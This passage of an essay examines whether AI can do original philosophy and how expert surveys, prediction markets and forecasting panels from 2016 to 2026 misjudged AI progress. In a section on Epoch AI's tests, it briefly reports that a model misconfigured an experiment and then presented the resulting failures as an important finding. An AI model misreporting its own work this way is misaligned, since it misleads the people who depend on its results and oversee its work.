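Bentham's Bulldog also describes how developers might have philosophers grade models' reasoning and help improve the models until they reason slightly better than the philosophers. Those models could then grade the next generation. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. It usually is for people, since many who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can see how good they are. Current models look less promising as graders because they marked the best assignments far too low in the British marking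 study, and this method needs graders who judge the best work accurately. Newer models tend to judge philosophical arguments better than older ones, so the weakness may not last.

The researcher Carl Shulman suggests another plan, in which developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask that system about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about morality, where the conclusions could depend entirely on the starting intuitions.

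The essay suggests trusting answers that different systems or methods agree on. Agreement is good evidence only if the systems don't share faults. The three models in the British study came from different companies but tended to make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar text could agree on a moral theory because it is common in that text.

Oliver Laas raises a more basic doubt in an Estonian radio commentary, *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("on automating philosophy"). He is responding to a book by Louis Vervoort, not to Forethought. Vervoort thinks that philosophers solve problems by mapping the existing answers and then building a consistent theory from them, and that models already do the mapping well. Laas argues that philosophers also create problems and new ways of understanding the world, as Socrates and Hegel did. He grants that models may be able to do this within the limits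 of their training data, but leaves open whether they could produce something that can't be derived from it, such as a new school of philosophy.

Few professional philosophers have founded a school, so a model could fail Laas's test and still write good journal articles. It is also hard to say what can be "derived" from training data, since even a new mathematical proof follows from old axioms. Laas's other point is that readers have more reason to trust Epicurus when he says that pleasure is the meaning of life, because he draws on the experience of a mortal creature like them and ChatGPT does not. That is a reason to prefer Epicurus on how to live, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an objection to Scanlon succeeds.

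Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have a reason to skip AI-written papers even if some are excellent. It accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But readers have limited time, and an argument that an expert has worked out in detail is more likely to be worth reading than one that an expert has only approved afterwards. This reason becomes weaker if AI papers turn out to be good as often as human ones.

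Finding that out requires graders, and cheap ones, such as language models, run into the same difficulty. In *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), the Japanese researchers Takeshita and Matsuda describe a system they built that reads a philosophy article, thinks of a response and writes it up as a commentary paper. They report that the papers reached a certain standard of coherence and structure, but language models did the grading. A reader who commented on the Forethought essay predicted that a superintelligence will tell us there are no objective moral truths, and that human philosophers like the blogger will refuse to accept it.

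### Models on open-ended research

Epoch AI, where Matthew Barnett worked when he made his bet with Caplan, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the tasks are philosophy, but some are similarly open-ended. Epoch grades the models by the standard it sets for employees, whereas the philosophy competition has no human standard for comparison.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria on average in the October 2026 round. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all the work. The models were better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at jobs that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned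 no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for having models grade each other's philosophy.

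This gives Laas's doubt some support. A philosopher who reuses known ideas and keeps the first objection that comes to mind can write a decent student essay but will have trouble with referees. The evidence doesn't show that models can't have new ideas, since they have solved open problems in mathematics. One explanation for the difference is that a model can learn from thousands of failed proofs if it can find out that they failed. If so, philosophy should be among the last subjects in which models become original. But planning research at Epoch differs from mathematics in many other ways too, and Fable 5.2's lead over a model of about the same age suggests the scores can still rise quickly.

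### Betting on a journal article

People on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, have bet on whether a leading philosophy journal will accept an original article by an AI before the end of 2028. The implied probability was 49 per cent in April 2025 and 45 per cent that June, the latest figure available. Only a few dozen people had traded, all before GPT-5 came out, so the figure is a poor guide to what informed people expect now.

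Under the rules, the article must be at least 3,000 words long and appear in one of 26 listed journals, from *Philosophical Review* to *Ratio*. It can't be mainly empirical or mathematical, or a close reading of a single text. The editor and referees must not know that AI wrote it, and nobody may suggest the topic or help with the content, research or prose. A person may submit it and make changes that the referees ask for. Goldstein's article doesn't qualify because he supplied the thesis, the journal knew about Claude's involvement, and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* isn't on the list.

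Under the bet's rules, a model may submit any number of papers, provided that no journal has more than one at a time. If each paper had a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, and the chances were independent, 20 papers would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. A model could therefore win the bet for its backers even if referees rejected nearly all of its papers. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-written referee reports have already turned up, so referees may not be reading every paper themselves.

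One commenter pointed out that for the answer to be yes, an academic would probably have to pose as the author and then confess, at some risk to their career. The price therefore combines the chance that AI can write such a paper with the chance that somebody tries it and admits it. A trader who put these chances at 80 and 55 per cent would arrive at 44 per cent, almost exactly the June price, despite being quite confident that AI can write the paper.

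Some journals are becoming more open to such work. In "Strokovna revija", an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* asks why the journal should reject an AI-written paper that the best human and AI reviewers agree is good enough. That journal isn't on the list, and a paper accepted by an editor who knows AI wrote it wouldn't count. If more editors take this view, AI-written philosophy could become ordinary in journals while the market still resolves to no.

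## Surveys, panels and tournaments revise their dates, 2023 to 2026

Only a few dozen people traded on whether a leading philosophy journal will accept an AI's article, but 2,778 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' third survey in October 2023, nearly four times as many as in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys, so the new answers give some idea of how far experts changed their minds once language models began to get good marks.

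### What AI researchers expected after GPT-4

AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal to the two conferences it had used for its earlier survey, and collected 18,459 working email addresses. It first offered a $50 reward to one small group and nothing to another, then offered the reward to everyone after the paid group replied more often. The response rate was 15 per cent, a little lower than the year before, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

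Each task received about 250 forecasts, compared with 42 for the essay in 2016, so a few odd answers had much less effect on the results. But only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

Grace and colleagues compare the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The forecast date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier. Since a year had passed between the surveys, the average forecast wait was about two years shorter. If respondents had repeated the waits from 2022, as Alexander's extension of Platt's law predicts, every date would have moved a year later.

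The forecasts for very advanced AI changed more. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts reports that the date for automating the work of AI researchers moved 25 years earlier, and that respondents now expected a machine-written bestseller in about 2030.

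The larger sample doesn't explain these changes. Respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave a date for high-level machine intelligence within about three months of the date the others gave. GPT-4 and its rivals are the most likely reason, although we can't tell from the survey which events changed people's minds. The change was smaller at the early end of the forecast, where respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, two years earlier than in 2022 but two years later than in 2016.

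### The essay is still in the future

By October 2023 GPT-4 had received several As from Harvard instructors, so a machine could probably already write a highly graded school history essay. The survey's respondents didn't think machines could do this yet, although they expected only one of the other 38 tasks, writing simple Python code, to be achieved sooner.

Grace and colleagues show the essay's new date only on a chart, but their appendix allows an estimate. Among people given the fixed-probabilities framing, the average wait for an even chance was 1.24 years shorter than in 2022, after the most extreme answers were excluded. The median wait in 2022 was three years, so the new one was probably about two, which again gives a date of roughly 2025. The difference has a p-value of 0.09, so it could be due to chance. On the combined forecast, the essay appears to be one of the 11 tasks whose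 dates moved slightly later.

This was the second survey in a row in which the date given for the essay was too late, and the mistake is harder to excuse than the one in 2022. Respondents to the earlier survey hadn't seen ChatGPT, while those in 2023 could have typed the question about whaling into GPT-4. Some may have doubted that its essay would deserve high grades, or taken "plagiarism detectors" to include software that looks for AI writing. It seems more likely that most answered quickly and assumed that anything on a list of future milestones hadn't happened yet. Respondents took a median of 16 minutes to complete the survey, which covered much more than the four tasks each person saw.

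### Five dates from one survey

The wording of the question still made a large difference. For high-level machine intelligence, the combined forecast gave an even chance within 17 years when respondents saw the fixed-probabilities framing, and within 34 years when they saw the fixed-years framing. Even the longer wait was shorter than the 37 years that AI Impacts had reported for both framings together in 2022, so the move to earlier dates is real. But the 17-year difference between framings was larger than the 13-year change between the two surveys.

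The gap between the two framings also appears in Adamczewski's medians of the raw answers, so curve-fitting didn't create it. People given the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50 per cent chance 20 years away. People given the fixed-years framing put the chance at 30 per cent within 20 years and 50 per cent within 40.

He also noticed that other writers cite the date for automating all tasks far more often than the much later date for automating all occupations. Because the two should mean nearly the same thing, he pooled the answers and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which gave an even chance of full automation by 2073. He had little confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 is a defensible summary of the same survey rather than a correction of 2047.

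| What respondents considered | How analysts combined the answers | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Fixed-probabilities framing only | 2040 |
| All tasks | Both framings | 2047 |
| All tasks | Fixed-years framing only | 2057 |
| All tasks and all occupations | Both framings, using medians | 2073 |
| All occupations | Both framings | 2116 |

Adamczewski prefers to report a range, and suggests a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The respondents disagreed more than this range shows. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

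The researchers also estimated a date indirectly. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15 to cover the rest. The median estimate was 19 years. This method assumes steady progress, but 60 per cent of respondents thought that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, so the estimates should be too long. Even so, 19 years is shorter than the 24 years from the direct question, and far shorter than the 93 years for occupations.

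AI Impacts has since run another survey, but no results appear to be public. In July 2025, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog still had no post about them in January 2026. The latest forecast dates from the largest survey of AI researchers are therefore more than three years old, even though the journal version of the paper came out in October 2025.

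### A Millennium Prize problem, 24 years early

The 2023 survey added seven tasks. One required a machine to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics "without more input from humans", such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of 27 years, or 2050, for this task, the longest for any of the 39 tasks.

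OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems on 8 September 2026. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

The condition about human input leaves some room for argument. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, and a strict judge might not count the proof. However, the survey also allowed less famous problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture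 about distances between points in a plane, and that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. Judged by either result, the forecast was about 24 years too late.

A median of 2050 leaves only a small chance of early success. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a median of 27 years, like the one used above for the essay, gives a chance of about 1.5 per cent within three years. The survey's combined curve probably gives a somewhat higher chance, because a few respondents expected very fast progress, but the survey's forecast would still have scored badly on the Brier score.

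The respondents also got the order wrong. These are the six tasks that they expected to take more than ten years:

| Task | Forecast wait in years |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 |
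| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The respondents expected a machine to write a good machine-learning paper eight years before it solved a famous mathematical problem. Yet after the Navier–Stokes proof, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees' research. This counts against the order they expected, but it doesn't prove that the paper will come later, because Epoch's tasks aren't conference papers. The respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people.

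Respondents even put the solution of a Millennium Prize problem three years later than high-level machine intelligence. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could do everything better than people and still fail at problems that people hadn't solved either. But different respondents answered the two questions, and few of those who expected machines to surpass every mathematician by 2047 would presumably have said that the famous problems would take longer.

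The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to judge. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 make the 22-year forecast look much too long. But the task also requires the machine to choose the theorems, and solving problems that people have posed doesn't test that choice.

### Forecasts that came true late

Experts predicted progress in mathematics and essay writing too late, but some of their other forecasts were too early. The table below compares median dates from the 2016 survey, in the fixed-probabilities framing, with the dates when, in Alexander's judgment, machines first did the tasks.

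| Task | Forecast in 2016 | First done, as judged in 2023 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write the school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | None |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
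| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Mid-2021 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 2 years too early |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too early |

Respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have noticed, as Levermore had, that AI was doing better in language than in robotics and games. Their dates for laundry, Lego and Angry Birds appear to have moved later again, while their dates for most language tasks moved earlier.

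Forecasts that were too late show much larger errors so far than forecasts that were too early. When a task hasn't been done by its forecast date, the error so far is only the time since that date, so the laundry forecast could have been at most two years out by 2023. But if a 2023 survey forecasts a task for 2050 and AI does it in 2026, the forecast is 24 years out. Averaging the errors so far would therefore exaggerate how pessimistic the experts were. Counting how many tasks came before and after their median dates is fairer, and for the 2016 survey Alexander's count in 2023 was six each way.

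### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know their field but have no special training in prediction. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics, but few of them work on AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, brought both kinds of people together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It rewarded the 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They mainly forecast the chance of catastrophe from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they also made short-term forecasts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by the middle of 2025. Those 38 covered renewable energy, carbon capture and bioweapons,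 among other subjects, as well as scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the specialists did about equally well over all 38 questions, but not on the questions about AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the specialists had given 24.6 per cent.

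Both figures are low. If every forecast had equalled its group's average, the Brier penalty on these outcomes would have been 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.57 for the specialists, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50 per cent. If the individual forecasts varied around those averages, the groups' penalties were higher.

But a low average probability for events that happened doesn't by itself prove bad forecasting. Someone who rightly gives ten events a 10 per cent chance each should expect one of them to happen, and will look badly wrong if readers see only that one. The specialists' lead has a similar weakness, because a group that gives higher probabilities to every kind of AI progress will always do better on the progress that occurred. A full comparison would also count advances that forecasters thought possible but that didn't happen.

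Still, the result fits the surveys, since AI Impacts' respondents also gave dates in the summer of 2022 that turned out too late. The participants made these forecasts that summer and autumn, just before ChatGPT came out. Good forecasters often start from base rates, which may have misled the superforecasters as it misled Caplan. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters must have been more accurate on other subjects.

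### A year of benchmarks and revenue

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast what AI would do by the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, who had mostly found the survey through X or a newsletter. They differed greatly from the AI Impacts respondents. About three quarters had some experience of working on or studying AI, usually five years or less. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

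People with such views might have been expected to predict too much progress. On benchmarks they mostly didn't.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python programs | 71.7 per cent | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
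| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35 per cent | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5 per cent | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24 per cent | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the program the model starts with and a score of 1 matches human experts. The RE-Bench forecast was almost exactly right, but the result comes from a single model that took only five of the seven tests. Some forecasters had not looked closely at the scale, since they predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven tests.

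Three of the starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The organisers added these results several weeks after the survey opened, so some early forecasters saw much lower scores, such as 2 per cent for FrontierMath and 55 per cent for SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it made that judgment when the result was 66.3 per cent. Against the later figure of 72.6 per cent, the forecast was almost 13 points too low. The forecasters expected the models to gain about 36 points, and they gained 48. On Cybench the forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

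The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Epoch AI was puzzled and doubted that faulty questions were the reason, since other analyses had put the share of bad questions at 5 to 10 per cent. According to Epoch AI's later page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had checked rejected correct solutions. Faulty questions may therefore have mattered more than it first seemed, in which case part of the forecasters' error was about the test rather than the models.

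The forecasters also gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI did so in all three areas that had a result:

- cybersecurity, to which they had given 60 per cent
- the ability of models to act on their own, 65 per cent
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 30 per cent

The Brier score for these medians is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to say much about skill. The weapons forecast added the most error. Many people argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, but OpenAI's definition also covered giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

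The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

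They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by organisers of the survey, likewise describes the forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

The survey doesn't show that people who expect very advanced AI soon are better at predicting it. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The short horizon and the kind of question probably helped forecasters more. They had to look only one year ahead, and a benchmark has a clear result and a recent score to start from. The AI Impacts respondents had no such score when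 they gave a date for an essay that "would receive high grades".

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. A change in its forecasts means that members have changed their minds, whereas a change in AI Impacts' forecasts can come from a change in who replied, because mostly different people answer its surveys each time.

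In an early set of questions, panelists again guessed too low, this time about the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but noted that the problems change every few months, so later scores could be lower.

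### What did 23 per cent mean?

The panel's best-known early result also had a problem. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the November 2025 post that announced the panel, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress a 28 per cent chance.

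Those probabilities were actually panelists' predictions of what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each description as the best match for what had happened. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post appeared, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

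Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the panelist expects 15 per cent to choose "rapid" anyway, because people disagree about what they have seen. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15, or 30 per cent. A reader who mistook that share for a probability would think the panelist gave rapid progress a 30 per cent chance instead of 20.

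The institute asked the question indirectly because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people disagree about whether it occurred, whereas the panel's votes can simply be counted in 2030. After the criticism, it changed the report and the post to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also accepted that it should have said panelists were choosing the best match among three scenarios, not judging whether every detail would come true.

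The correction makes the report accurate, but we still can't know what panelists had in mind. The question and its descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had given his own probability by mistake. Others may have done the same, so the 23 per cent is probably a mixture of answers to two questions.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could make panelists think fast progress more likely. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute replied that someone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

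A year later, the complaint looks weaker for research than for robots. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In mathematics, AI had gone well beyond that by autumn 2026, more than four years before the scenario ends. Each scenario ties progress in research to progress in housework, so anyone who expects one much sooner than the other will find it hard to choose a scenario.

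### Three hours and six minutes

The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in June. One question used a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in much less time.

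When the survey opened, the longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. Panelists predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median predictions as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months.

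On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and about nine tenths of the experts' figure, with more than seven months left. Because the question is about the longest horizon, later models can only raise the answer. Several stronger ones have come out since, so the panel's forecasts will very probably be too low.

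Anthropic had been working on Mythos for some time and had announced it in April, so the jump took longer than 18 days. METR's figure of 1.5 hours described the models it had tested, and panelists who started from it were using an outdated number. The AI Digest forecasters also started from outdated revenue figures.

The panelists also forecast when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more with 80 per cent success. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but now they expected this milestone two years earlier than the experts did. The two groups gave similar chances of artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercial system that does better than 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in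 every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date for this, but it leaves out a condition. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 is their median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent (0.8 × 50 per cent). Their 75 per cent point, on the same condition, is 2065, which puts an even overall chance at around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

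Nine months after its first survey, the panel expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than it had before. Panelists rated the effect on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74 per cent of people stayed within a point of their earlier answer.
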